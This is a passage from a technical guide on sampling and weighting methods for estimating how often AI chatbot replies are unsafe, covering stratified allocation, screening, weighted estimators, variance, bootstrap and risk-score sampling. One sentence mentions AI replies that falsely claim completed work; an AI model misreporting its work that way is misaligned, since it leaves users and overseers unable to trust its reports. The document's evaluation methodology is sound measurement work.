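In the same experiments, Neyman allocation sometimes did worse than simple random sampling. On one dataset, it gave too few labels to the images on which the classifier was most confident, where accuracy varied more than predicted. It did consistently well only when the predictions came from a stronger model and the researchers had calibrated them by adjusting the confidence scores to match actual accuracy. Fogliato and colleagues recommend proportional division by default.

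The large gains in that study came from groups built to separate right answers from wrong ones. Topics separate safe replies from unsafe ones far less well, since most replies on every topic are safe. In the running example, dividing the sample proportionally by segment narrows the overall margin of error by less than 1% compared with a simple random sample.

*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) adapts prediction-powered inference to samples drawn separately from each group. The human labels only have to correct the automated rater's errors. The best number of labels in each group is therefore proportional to the group's share times the standard deviation of the gap between the human label and the rater's score, after scaling that score to reflect how useful it is. Fisch and colleagues estimated this standard deviation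 from the rater's own confidence on unlabeled examples. If that confidence is misleading, the resulting confidence interval can be wider, but it still has the right coverage in large samples.

On a dataset of document summaries, 300 human ratings with this method gave about the same precision as 600 ratings without the automated rater. Much of that gain came from simply using the rater. Switching from proportional to confidence-based division helped considerably on a dataset of galaxy images but only modestly on the two language datasets.

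The guess can also improve during labeling. *TS-Neyman* (2026) proposes an adaptive version of Neyman allocation that uses Thompson sampling, which repeatedly draws a plausible value for each unknown quantity and acts as if it were correct. But all three methods are designed to estimate one overall score, so an evaluator who also needs a precise crisis rate still has to set a minimum sample size for that segment.

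### Overlapping segments and crossed groups

The number of combinations of language, age and topic grows much faster than a labeling budget. Ten languages, four age bands and eight topics make 320 cells. Dividing 3,000 conversations equally would put about nine in each cell. Even a 5-point margin of error at an 8% unsafe rate requires 114 conversations per cell, or 36,480 in total.

Most evaluators don't need a result for every cell. Each conversation counts towards a language, an age band and a topic at once, so a balanced sample of 3,000 would contain 300 conversations per language, 750 per age band and 375 per topic. The evaluator can set targets for these 22 segments and for a few important cells, such as teenagers in crisis, without filling the rest. The method in *On sample allocation for efficient domain estimation* can also handle precision targets for groups that cut across the ones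 used for sampling.

Oversampling by topic does little to improve results by age. Suppose teenagers account for 10% of conversations in each segment of the running example. Equal division yields 300 teenage conversations, but only 100 of them come from general chat, which makes up 95% of teenagers' traffic. The square-root rule yields 229 from general chat. An evaluator who wants a reliable figure for all teenagers should therefore either sample teenagers separately or avoid dividing the sample equally by topic.

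When segments overlap, drawing from each one separately makes conversations in the overlap more likely to be selected. If an evaluator draws 1 in 50 teenage conversations and independently draws 1 in 20 crisis conversations, a teenager's crisis conversation can be selected in either draw. Its chance of selection is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95, or 6.9%, so its weight is about 14.5 instead of 50 or 20. It is simpler to divide traffic into cells that don't overlap, choose a sampling rate for each, and draw once.

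### Screening when membership is unknown

An evaluator can oversample a language or product directly if the logs record it, but has to screen traffic to find crisis conversations. *Methods for oversampling rare subpopulations in social surveys* (2009) draws the same distinction and lists large-scale screening and two-phase sampling among the methods for groups that existing records don't identify.

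*A Maximin Optimal Approach for Sampling Designs in Two-phase Studies* (Wang, Wang and Miao, 2023) describes a two-phase design, in which researchers collect easily obtained information on everyone and harder-to-obtain information on only a subset. For a chatbot, the evaluator draws a large random sample of traffic, screens it for topic, and grades a random selection from each topic. If crisis conversations make up 1% of traffic, finding 707 of them means screening about 70,700 conversations. A person who spent 30 seconds on each would need about 590 hours, so an automated classifier usually has to do most of the screening.

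The design then has to account for the classifier's mistakes. The earlier classifier catches 90% of crisis conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others, so fewer than half of the flagged conversations concern a crisis. Graders would have to read about 1,485 flagged conversations to find 707 about crises. In a million conversations, the classifier would also miss 1,000 crisis conversations among the 981,100 it left unflagged. If the evaluator spent the remaining 1,515 labels there, they would expect to find one or two. Each would represent about 648 crisis conversations, so a single unsafe reply among them would add about 6.5 points to the estimated rate of unsafe replies in crisis conversations.

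The evaluator can therefore estimate the unsafe rate precisely for crisis conversations that the classifier catches, but not for those it misses. Lowering the classifier's threshold would catch more crisis conversations, but graders would also have to read more false alarms.

Smith (2019), in *Booster samples of marginal groups vs separate focussed studies*, gives conditions under which sampling some groups more heavily is an effective way to reach a rare population. The rare population must be much more common in those groups than elsewhere, those groups must contain most of the rare population, and collecting the data must not cost much more than checking who belongs to it. The classifier in this example satisfies the first two conditions. The third holds if the reviewer who confirms the topic can grade the reply in the same reading, but not if grading requires a clinician.

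An evaluator can also start with a random sample and then add cases from a rare segment. Srinath (2013), in *Design Effects in Surveys that Require Oversampling of Certain Subpopulations*, analyzes a survey in which interviewers question a random sample, then screen more people and keep only members of the target group. In his example, the group makes up 20% of the population, the first sample has 100 people, and screening another 50 adds about ten members. The variance of the overall estimate ranges from 12% below to 9% above that of a simple random sample of 110, depending on how the group differs from everyone else.

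In the running example, the evaluator could grade 2,300 random conversations, of which about 23 would involve crises, and then screen another 68,000 to find and grade about 680 more crisis conversations. If the screening is accurate and the traffic shares are known, these roughly 2,980 labels would give a margin of 2.0 points for crisis conversations and about 0.42 points overall. The first 2,300 would also remain a simple random sample of all traffic, which the evaluator could use for questions they had not thought of beforehand.

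Several evaluations can share the work of screening. Smith cites two long-running American surveys, the Health and Retirement Study and the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which did this where their target groups overlapped. A company that evaluates self-harm, medical advice and conversations with minors could screen one large sample for all three.

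## Weighting the sample back to real use

The evaluator in the running example found 120 unsafe replies in 3,000 conversations, an unsafe rate of 4.0%. Crisis conversations make up a third of that sample but only 1% of real traffic, so the evaluator has to weight the results to estimate the unsafe rate in real use.

### The weighted rate

Suppose the traffic contains *N* conversations, of which *N<sub>h</sub>* belong to segment *h*. The evaluator grades *n<sub>h</sub>* of these at random and finds that a share *p̂<sub>h</sub>* are unsafe. Then *N<sub>h</sub>p̂<sub>h</sub>* estimates the number of unsafe replies in the whole segment, counting one reply per conversation. Adding these numbers across segments and dividing by *N* gives the stratified mean, in which *W<sub>h</sub>* is the traffic share *N<sub>h</sub>*/*N*:

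$$\hat{p}_{st} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_h N_h\,\hat{p}_h = \sum_h W_h\,\hat{p}_h$$

In the running example this is 0.95 × 1% + 0.04 × 3% + 0.01 × 8%, or 1.15%.

The evaluator can get the same answer from the weights of individual conversations. If the logs hold a million conversations, each sampled general-chat conversation stands for 950 real ones, each health conversation for 40 and each crisis conversation for 10. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which dates from 1952, adds up the weights of the unsafe replies and divides by *N*:

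$$\hat{p}_{HT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} w_i\,y_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\pi_i}$$

Here *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 for an unsafe reply and 0 for a safe one, and *π<sub>i</sub>* is the conversation's chance of selection. The sum is 10 × 950 + 30 × 40 + 80 × 10, or 11,500 unsafe replies per million conversations, which is again 1.15%. This version works for any probability sample, even if every conversation has a different chance of selection.

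After weighting, one unsafe reply in general chat counts as much as 95 in crisis conversations. General chat is the safest segment, but it accounts for about 83% of the estimated unsafe replies.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) shows how large the correction can be. The study looked for security vulnerabilities in skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with code, that extend an AI agent. Skills with bundled scripts made up 11.5% of the 31,132 skills in the dataset, but the researchers deliberately raised their share of the sample to 40%. Weighting reduced the estimated vulnerability rate from 38.7% to 27.3%. Automated detection on the full dataset gave 26.1%. The researchers multiplied a weight for scripts by a weight for the website that hosted each skill. This shortcut is exact if scripts are equally common on both websites, in both the population and the sample.

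Some evaluators prefer not to combine the groups. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from real long-term conversations, has one set of user messages sampled in proportion to traffic and another enriched with messages that require memory of earlier conversations. It computes all traffic rates from the proportional set alone, because a simple pooled rate would describe neither population. A weighted estimate could use both sets only if each enriched message had a known chance of selection.

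### When the population size is unknown

An evaluator may know each conversation's chance of selection but not how many conversations there were. The sum of the weights estimates that number, and dividing by it gives the Hájek estimator:

$$\hat{p}_{H} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

*Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that the two estimators give the same result when the weights add up to *N*. The weights add up to *N* in the running example because the evaluator fixed the sample at 1,000 conversations per segment.

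The Horvitz-Thompson and Hájek estimates differ when the number of sampled conversations varies by chance. Suppose a logging system keeps each general-chat conversation with a chance of 1 in 950. It happens to keep 1,050 instead of the expected 1,000, and 10 of the 1,050 are unsafe. The other two segments are unchanged, so the weights add up to 1,047,500 instead of 1,000,000. For the share of safe replies, the Horvitz-Thompson estimate is 103.6%, which is impossible, and the Hájek estimate is 98.9%. For the share of unsafe replies, the estimates are 1.15% and 1.10%, so the choice of method matters much less when the outcome is rare.

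*Worth Weighting?* (2017) describes a tradeoff between two estimators. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator is correct on average but highly variable, partly because it doesn't adjust for the actual sample size. The Hájek estimator has a small bias that shrinks in inverse proportion to the expected sample size, and often has a smaller overall error. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses the Hájek estimator for its stability when estimating failure rates of code-writing language models from samples with very unequal selection chances.

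The Horvitz-Thompson estimator sometimes gives better intervals than the Hájek estimator. *Approximate Design-Based Intervals for Downsampled Cross-Sectional Market Aggregates* (2026) compared the two on financial data with a known total. Horvitz-Thompson had errors about twice as large on average, but its intervals had better coverage, most visibly for Hong Kong data with 5% of records retained (91.5%, against 84.9% for Hájek). An evaluator who knows every segment's traffic share can use the stratified mean instead of either estimator.

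### The margin of error for the weighted rate

The evaluator drew the three samples independently, so the variance of the weighted rate is the sum of three separate variances. Multiplying an estimate by a constant multiplies its variance by the square of that constant, which gives

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\hat{p}_{st}) = \sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{\hat{p}_h(1-\hat{p}_h)}{n_h}$$

The next table applies the formula to the running example.

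| Segment | Weight per conversation | Contribution to the overall rate | Share of the variance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| General chat | 950 | 0.95 points | 99.4% |
| Health advice | 40 | 0.12 points | 0.5% |
| Crisis conversations | 10 | 0.08 points | 0.1% |

The standard error is 0.30 percentage points and the margin of error is 0.59, so the interval runs from about 0.56% to 1.74%. Almost all the uncertainty comes from general chat, where the evaluator found only ten unsafe replies, so grading another 1,000 crisis conversations would barely change the overall margin.

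The unweighted rate has a margin of 0.7 points, so its interval runs from 3.3% to 4.7% and misses the weighted rate entirely.

Standard survey software can compute the variance, but its treatment of very small segments needs checking. For example, Erbas Oz and colleagues (2020), in *Modelling Complex Survey Data Using R, SAS, SPSS and Stata*, set all four packages to treat a segment with a single sampled unit as adding nothing to the variance, and they warn that this can understate the uncertainty.

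The Hájek estimator needs a different formula because its denominator also varies. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, uses the following version for a survey of 1,999 US users of AI assistants:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\hat{p}_{H}) = \frac{n}{n-1}\,\frac{\sum_i w_i^2\,(y_i-\hat{p}_H)^2}{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}$$

This formula requires only the weights and outcomes, not the segment labels. In the running example, it also gives a margin of 0.59 points. If the segments had very different unsafe rates, the margin would be too wide, because the formula ignores the precision gained by fixing the number of conversations from each segment.

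### Kish's effective sample size

Unequal weights usually make an overall estimate less precise than a simple random sample of the same size. Kish's effective sample size measures this loss from the weights alone:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If all the weights are equal, the effective sample size equals the actual sample size. In the running example, the weights add to 1,000,000 and their squares to 904,200,000, so the effective sample size is about 1,106. Dividing 3,000 by 1,106 gives a design effect of 2.71, so the variance is 2.71 times what a simple random sample of 3,000 would give.

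The exact design effect is lower. For a simple random sample of 3,000 conversations with an unsafe rate of 1.15%, the variance of the estimated rate would be 0.0115 × 0.9885 / 3,000, or 0.00000379. The stratified variance is 0.00000899, which is 2.37 times as large. The stratified sample therefore estimates the overall rate about as precisely as a simple random sample of 1,265 conversations would.

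Kish's formula gives a higher figure because it assumes that outcomes have the same average and variance in every segment. In the running example, general chat has the fewest labels relative to its traffic, but its outcomes also vary least, with a variance of 0.0099 compared with 0.0114 across all traffic. This lower variance accounts for nearly all of the gap between 2.71 and 2.37. Differences in average unsafe rates alone would reduce the design effect only to 2.70.

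The gap between Kish's formula and the exact design effect can be larger. Kalton and colleagues consider two regions with 80% and 20% of a population and a sample of 1,000 from each. Kish's formula gives a design effect of 1.36 whatever the survey measures. If 50% of people in the large region and 80% in the small one have some characteristic, the exact design effect is 1.35. If the percentages are swapped, it is 1.16. With 5% in the large region and 50% in the small one, it falls to 0.67, so this sample is more precise than a simple random sample of the same size. Kish's formula can never show such a gain because its result is always at least 1.

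The formula is still useful for planning, because it doesn't require outcomes, and for monitoring a sampling system, as in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026). Once labels are available, the evaluator should use the exact variance. Putting 1,106 into the simple formula for a proportion would give a margin of 0.63 points instead of 0.59.

### Weighting the estimate but not the error

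A much more serious mistake is to put the weighted rate and the full sample size into the simple formula:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.0115 \times 0.9885}{3{,}000}} = 0.0038$$

The result is a margin of 0.38 points, when the correct margin is 0.59. The error is hard to notice because the estimate is correct, but an interval this narrow would contain the true rate only about 80% of the time.

This is the most common way to overstate the precision of a weighted result. *How Big of a Problem is Analytic Error in Secondary Analyses* (West, Sakshaug and Aurelien, 2016) reviewed 145 papers, reports and book chapters that used data from three surveys of US scientists and engineers. About 55% used the weights, but fewer than 8% accounted for the sample design when computing standard errors. The public data files may have contributed, because they included the weights but not the design information, which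 researchers had to request.

Proper weighting can widen an interval considerably. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) estimated how often two agent skills that are safe separately become risky together. The researchers checked 20 flagged cases for each of ten risk patterns. Weighting the patterns equally produced an estimate of 4.34%, with an interval from 3.67% to 5.01%. Weighting them by how often they occurred produced an estimate of 4.05%, with an interval from 2.52% to 6.10%. The narrower interval describes an artificial population in which all ten patterns are equally common.

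### Weights within a segment

Weighting doesn't change the crisis segment's 8% rate or its margin of error. Every sampled crisis conversation has a weight of 10, so the weights cancel in (80 × 10) / (1,000 × 10). The design effect of 2.71 applies only to the overall rate, and dividing the 1,000 crisis conversations by it would overstate the segment's uncertainty.

The weights don't cancel if they vary within the segment. This can happen when two overlapping samples both include some of the segment's conversations, or when the evaluator samples flagged and unflagged traffic at different rates. It also happens when the evaluator reports on a segment that contains conversations from several of the segments used for sampling.

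Teenagers in the running example are such a segment. Suppose 1 of their 100 sampled conversations in general chat is unsafe, 3 of 100 in health advice and 8 of 100 in crises. The unweighted rate for teenagers is 12 out of 300, or 4%. The weighted rate is 1.15%, because general chat makes up most of teenagers' traffic. By Kish's formula, the 300 conversations have an effective sample size of about 111. The approximate margin of error is 1.9 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate.

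Deleting everyone else from the dataset before analysing the teenagers can give the wrong standard error, as So and colleagues warn. The number of teenagers in each topic's sample varies by chance, and the software needs the full sample to account for this. Survey packages have a subpopulation option for such analyses. In West and colleagues' review, only about 11% of the studies that took a design-based approach analysed subpopulations appropriately.

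### Trimming extreme weights

A few very large weights can make an estimate unstable. In the earlier screening example, one or two graded conversations represented the 10% of crisis conversations that the classifier missed. Each had a weight of about 648, compared with about 13 for crisis conversations from flagged traffic.

Trimming means capping the largest weights. Suppose the unsafe rate is 8% for the crisis conversations that the classifier catches and 20% for those it misses, so the true rate is 9.2%. With the full weights, the standard error is roughly 3.5 points. Capping the weights at 100 reduces it to about 1.2 points, but the estimate then averages about 8.2%, one point too low. The capped estimate would usually be closer to the true rate, but its nominal 95% interval would contain that rate only about 86% of the time, because the interval doesn't allow for the bias.

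Trimming biases the estimate because it reduces the weight of the conversations that the sample underrepresents most. In this example, the missed conversations' share of the total weight falls from about 10% to under 2%. If failures are concentrated in those conversations, trimming makes the system look safer than it is.

Zong, Zhu and Zou (2018), in *Improved Horvitz-Thompson Estimator in Survey Sampling*, propose a version of trimming that raises any selection chance below a threshold to that threshold. They report that this improves accuracy on simulated and real data but introduces a relatively small bias. Oh and colleagues also describe the bias from trimming as small, but its size depends on how different the trimmed units are from the rest.

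Trimming helps little when much of the sample has the large weight. Halving the weight of general chat in the running example would narrow the margin only from 0.59 to 0.56 points, and would move the estimate from 1.15% to 1.29%. An evaluator who trims should choose the cap before seeing the outcomes and report the untrimmed estimate too.

### Adjusting to known totals

An evaluator can also adjust the weights so that the weighted sample matches totals from the logs. If the sample contains 1,050 general-chat conversations and the logs contain 950,000, each sampled conversation gets a weight of about 905 instead of 950. Survey statisticians call this post-stratification. If the evaluator knows the totals for each language and each product but not for every combination, raking adjusts the weights to match the language totals, then the product totals, and repeats until both match.

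These adjustments can correct chance imbalances and some of the bias from missing data, but incorrect totals introduce bias. Zou recruited users of AI assistants from an online panel. Weighting the sample to match all US adults would have made it look more like people who don't use AI, so Zou estimated the age, education and industry of AI users from census data and published adoption rates, and weighted the sample to match those estimates. The results still depend on those rates, and on panel members resembling other AI users with the same characteristics.

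Adding more totals can also reduce precision. Zou's weights for age and education alone had a design effect of 1.1, which gave the 1,999 respondents an effective sample size of about 1,800. Adding industry raised the design effect to 1.5 and cut the effective sample size to about 1,300. A category with very few sampled conversations can get extreme weights, so the evaluator may have to merge it with a similar one.

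Kish's formula can be misleading after such an adjustment. Kalton and colleagues give the example of a survey that adjusts its weights to the known numbers of men and women and then estimates the proportion of women. That estimate has no sampling error, yet the formula would show a loss of precision. The formula also overstates the loss, to a lesser degree, for any outcome closely related to the known totals.

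### A bootstrap that follows the design

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, which helps when an estimate is too complicated for a simple variance formula. For the running example, the evaluator draws 1,000 conversations from each of the general-chat, health and crisis samples with replacement, so the same conversation can appear more than once. The evaluator then calculates the weighted rate and repeats the procedure a few thousand times. The standard deviation of the resulting rates estimates the standard error, and the middle 95% of them run from about 0.6% to 1.8%.

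A bootstrap that ignores the design can fail in several ways, as the next table shows.

| How the evaluator resamples | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Within each segment, then weights the results | 1.15% | 0.59 points |
| From all 3,000 together, without weights | 4.0% | 0.70 points |
| From all 3,000 together, favouring conversations in proportion to their weights | 1.15% | 0.38 points |

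The last method repeats the mistake of using the full sample size in the error formula. Each resample resembles real traffic, but the method draws 3,000 conversations as if the original sample had contained 3,000 independent pieces of evidence about that traffic.

The evaluator could also resample all 3,000 conversations together, keeping each one's weight. The number of general-chat conversations then varies between resamples, although the evaluator had fixed it at 1,000. This makes almost no difference for the unsafe rate here. But the same procedure with the Horvitz-Thompson estimator gives a margin of 4.7 points for the share of safe replies, which should have the same margin as the unsafe share.

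Resampling within segments needs a correction when a segment is small. The ordinary method understates the variance of a segment with *n<sub>h</sub>* conversations by a fraction 1/*n<sub>h</sub>*, which is negligible for 1,000 conversations but 20% for five. *A Comparison of Existing Bootstrap Algorithms for Multi-Stage Sampling Designs* (Chen, Haziza and Mashreghi, 2022) describes a method by Rao and colleagues that fixes this by rescaling the weights. In its simplest form, the evaluator draws *n<sub>h</sub>* − 1 conversations from the segment and multiplies each one's weight by *n<sub>h</sub>*/(*n<sub>h</sub>* − 1) every time it appears.

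If a segment's sample contains no failures, every resample will also contain none, so rescaling does not help. If the evaluator had found no unsafe replies in general chat, both the bootstrap and the variance formula would give an overall rate of 0.20% with a margin of only 0.05 points. But if the true unsafe rate in general chat were 0.2%, the true overall rate would be 0.39%, and a sample of 1,000 general chat conversations would still contain no failures about 14% of the time.

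The resampling also has to match how the evaluator selected the data. If the evaluator drew users first and then graded several conversations from each, the bootstrap should resample users, keeping each user's conversations together. *Can a List Experiment Improve Validity of Abortion Measurement?* does the equivalent for a household survey, drawing whole local clusters with replacement 1,000 times, separately for urban and rural areas, and rescaling the weights each time.

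An organisation can let outsiders use the right bootstrap without giving them the design information. Statistics Canada, for example, provided 1,000 sets of bootstrap weights for *Factors Predicting Depression across Multiple Domains in a National Longitudinal Sample*. An analyst recalculates the estimate with each set and measures how much the results vary.

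## Sampling by predicted risk when failures are rare

Oversampling a segment yields more conversations from it, but few may contain failures. If 1 in 1,000 crisis replies were unsafe, a random sample of 1,000 would contain one unsafe reply on average, and 37% of samples that size would contain none. A classifier can assign each conversation a risk score, which is its prediction of how likely the conversation is to be unsafe. An evaluator who uses these scores to choose which conversations to grade can find more failures with the same number of labels.

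### Why the score doesn't bias the estimate

As in any probability sample, the evaluator weights each graded conversation by one divided by its chance of selection. If every conversation has some chance of selection, the weighted estimate is correct on average no matter how poorly the risk score predicts failures, though a poor score makes the estimate less precise.

The evaluator should use the score only to choose which conversations to grade. If they also counted high-scoring conversations as failures, the result would partly measure the classifier's predictions.

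### A crisis segment with a risk flag

The simplest risk score is a flag. In a variant of the running example, a classifier flags 10% of crisis conversations as likely to have unsafe replies, and the evaluator splits the segment's 1,000 labels equally between flagged and unflagged conversations.

| Crisis conversations | Share of crisis traffic | Graded | Unsafe | Unsafe rate | Added to the estimate by each failure |
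|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 10% | 500 | 70 | 14% | 0.02 points |
| Unflagged | 90% | 500 | 10 | 2% | 0.18 points |

The raw unsafe rate is 80 out of 1,000, or 8.0%. The weighted rate is 0.1 × 14% + 0.9 × 2%, or 3.2%, with a margin of error of 1.1 points. A simple random sample of 1,000 crisis conversations would contain about 32 failures and also have a margin of 1.1 points, so sampling by the flag yields more than twice as many failures but does not make the estimate more precise.

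The equal split includes too many flagged conversations. It samples them at nine times the rate of unflagged ones, although the standard deviation of their outcomes is only about 2.5 times as large. Under Neyman allocation, which makes sampling rates proportional to standard deviations, the evaluator would grade 216 flagged conversations and 784 unflagged ones. The margin would then be 1.0 points, the same as for a simple random sample of about 1,200.

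A better classifier would help much more. In this example, unflagged conversations contain more than half of all failures. If the unsafe rate were 30.2% in flagged conversations and 0.2% in unflagged ones, the overall rate would still be 3.2%, but the equal split would give a margin of about 0.5 points.

The equal split can still be the right choice for an evaluator who mainly wants examples of failures to fix. It yields 80 failures, compared with about 46 under Neyman allocation.

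### Pinterest's daily sample

Most classifiers produce a continuous score instead of a flag. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses such a score for sampling. The system has run daily for more than a year and estimates prevalence, the share of each day's views that went to content violating a given policy.

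Let *C<sub>j</sub>* be the number of views that item *j* received that day and *s<sub>j</sub>* its risk score. The sampling weight and the chance of selection on each draw are

$$w_j = C_j^{\nu}\,(s_j^{\gamma} + \epsilon), \qquad p_j = \frac{w_j}{\sum_k w_k}$$

This sampling weight raises an item's chance of selection and is different from the weight that later corrects the estimate. The exponent *ν* controls how strongly views affect selection, and *γ* does the same for the score. Pinterest sets both exponents to 1 in production. The small constant *ε* keeps every item's chance above zero. New items without a score get a substitute, such as the day's median score.

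A language model then labels each of the *m* sampled items. With *Y<sub>i</sub>* equal to 1 for a violation, the estimated prevalence is a ratio:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} C_i Y_i / p_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} C_i / p_i}$$

The numerator is proportional to the estimated number of views of violating content, and the denominator to the estimated number of all views. When both exponents are 1, the view counts cancel and each draw's weight is proportional to 1/(*s<sub>i</sub>* + *ε*). If *ε* is negligible, a violation with a score of 0.01 gets 90 times the weight of one with a score of 0.9.

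The numerator and denominator both vary by chance, so the ratio has no simple exact variance. Dobi and colleagues use linearization, which treats small errors in the ratio as a straight-line function of errors in its two parts:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\hat{\theta}) \approx \frac{1}{\hat{X}^2}\,\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m} e_i^2, \qquad e_i = \frac{C_i\,(Y_i-\hat{\theta})}{p_i}, \qquad \hat{X} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{C_i}{p_i}$$

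The residual *e<sub>i</sub>* is large when a draw has a large weight and an outcome far from the average. The formula is algebraically the same as the variance formula for the Hájek estimator, with *C<sub>i</sub>*/*p<sub>i</sub>* as the weight.

These equations assume that the same item can be drawn more than once. Pinterest can also sample without repeats in a single pass through its logs. The system draws a random number *U* between 0 and 1 for each item, computes −log(*U*)/*w<sub>j</sub>*, and keeps the *m* items with the smallest results. Dobi and colleagues report that the two methods give similar estimates for large populations.

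The same daily sample provides results for countries, age groups of content, and parts of the app. For each sampled item, Pinterest stores the number of views from each segment, *C<sub>ig</sub>*. The segment's estimate is

$$\hat{\theta}_g = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} C_{ig} Y_i / p_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} C_{ig} / p_i}$$

Replacing *C<sub>i</sub>* with *C<sub>ig</sub>* in the variance formula gives the segment's margin. If the logs contain the exact total of views in the segment, the evaluator can estimate just the number of violating views and divide it by that total.

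A single sample can be broken down in any number of ways, but not every breakdown will be precise. Pinterest labels about 50,000 items a day for one policy area. If a group of items received 0.1% of views and had typical risk scores, the sample would contain only about 50 items from that group. An evaluator who needs a reliable result for the group has to oversample it, for example by multiplying its sampling weights by ten.

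### How strongly to follow the score

Over a year of daily runs, adding the risk score to Pinterest's sampling weights raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone. Dobi and colleagues report only ratios because the actual rates are confidential.

Finding 6 to 11 times as many violations could narrow the margin of error by at most about 59% to 70%, because for rare violations with equal weights, the margin shrinks with the square root of the number found. Unequal weights reduce the benefit.

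Dobi and colleagues simulated the effect of increasing the score's exponent. They created 300,000 items with a violation rate of 0.5% and drew 500 samples of 10,000 items for each exponent.

| Score exponent *γ* | Interval width, relative to an exponent of 1 | Effective sample size, as a share of labels |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (score ignored) | about 1.9 | 100% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 43% |
| 2 | about 0.85 | 8% |
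| 4 | 2.9 | about 1% |

An exponent of 1 made the interval about 46% narrower than ignoring the score did. An exponent of 4 made it about 1.6 times as wide as ignoring the score did, even though violations made up 20% of that sample. Raising the exponent magnifies differences in weight. An item with a score of 0.1 weighs 9 times as much as one with a score of 0.9 when the exponent is 1, and 6,561 times as much when it is 4, so a few violations with low scores determine the whole estimate.

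The best exponent depends on what the score means. If the score is an accurate probability of failure, Neyman's rule suggests an exponent of about 0.5, because the standard deviation of a rare outcome is roughly the square root of its probability. The simulated score was not a probability. It averaged 0.2 among items that violated nothing, although only 1 in 200 items was a violation, so the real risk rose much faster than the score. Exponents between 1 and 2 therefore worked best.

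The simulation set the constant *ε* to one millionth, which gives every item a nonzero chance of being drawn, as formally required, but leaves that chance tiny for an item whose score is close to zero. If each conversation counts once and the exponent is 1, setting *ε* to the average score is equivalent to drawing half the sample uniformly and half in proportion to the score, so no conversation can have more than twice the weight it would have in a uniform sample.

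### What carries over to AI conversations

Pinterest's system is for content moderation, where one harmful image can receive thousands of views, but an AI reply usually has one reader. So an evaluator estimating a rate per conversation can set every *C<sub>j</sub>* to 1 and leave the rest of the method unchanged. View counts still matter for AI output that many people see, such as a generated summary at the top of a search page.

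An AI evaluator may not get as large an improvement as Pinterest, which already had safety models trained on its policies. The evaluator may have a good classifier for sexual content but a poor one for false claims about completed work, which can look like ordinary helpful replies. A small trial can measure the benefit. For a new policy, Dobi and colleagues recommend sampling with and without the risk score for a few days and comparing the interval widths and the number of violations found. They then recommend using the smallest exponent that finds enough violations while keeping the effective sample size above a minimum.

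Scores also become outdated, for example when a new model fails in ways its predecessor didn't. When Dobi and colleagues made their simulated score less accurate, the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but the interval became 27% wider with moderate deterioration and 63% wider with severe deterioration. When Pinterest updates a score model, it runs the old and new scores side by side to check for problems. The two estimates should agree within their margins of error.

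### When one failure dominates a small segment

Risk sampling gives the largest weights to the failures that the classifier missed. A large sample contains many such failures, so their effects average out, but a small segment may contain only one or two.

Suppose teenagers account for 10% of both the flagged and the unflagged crisis conversations in the example. The equal split would contain about 50 flagged and 50 unflagged conversations with teenagers. If failure rates for teenagers match everyone else's, the evaluator should expect seven unsafe replies in the flagged conversations and one in the unflagged conversations. In the next table, the number of failures is seven in the flagged conversations and varies in the unflagged ones.

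| Unflagged failures found | Probability | Estimated unsafe rate for teenagers | Margin of error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 36% | 1.4% | 1.0 points |
| 1 | 37% | 3.2% | 3.6 points |
| 2 | 19% | 5.0% | 5.0 points |

The true rate is 3.2%. The sample with no unflagged failures gives the narrowest interval, 0.4% to 2.4%, which excludes the true rate. The variance formula again adds no uncertainty for a group in which the evaluator found no failures.

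An evaluator can check whether one failure dominates the estimate by dividing its weight by the total weight of all failures. In the second row, the one unflagged failure accounts for 56% of the estimate, and removing that conversation would reduce the rate from 3.2% to 1.4%. The evaluator can also apply Kish's formula to the failures alone, which shows here that the eight failures provide about as much information as three equally weighted ones.

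The effective sample size for the whole dataset can fail to reveal this problem. In the simulation with a deteriorating score, it rose from 43% to 49% of the labels, but the interval became 63% wider because the sample contained fewer violations. Evaluators should report the number of failures in each segment. If none of the heavily weighted conversations failed, they should also report how many of those they graded.

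A failure that dominates the estimate may also be a labeling mistake. When prevalence rises unexpectedly, Pinterest relabels the same items and sends the violations that most affect the estimate to experts before accepting the increase. Dobi and colleagues describe a separate correction for labeling errors. Rechecking only the failures can only lower the estimate, so evaluators should also recheck some heavily weighted replies labeled safe. If the failure is real, it should stay in the data with its full weight, because it represents similar failures that the sample didn't include.

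### OpenAI's uniform sample

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach, which OpenAI announced in June 2026. The company takes conversations with an existing model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has an unreleased model write the next reply. A grader model then counts the failures to forecast how often the new model will fail after release. Every eligible user message has the same chance of selection, so the forecast needs no weights.

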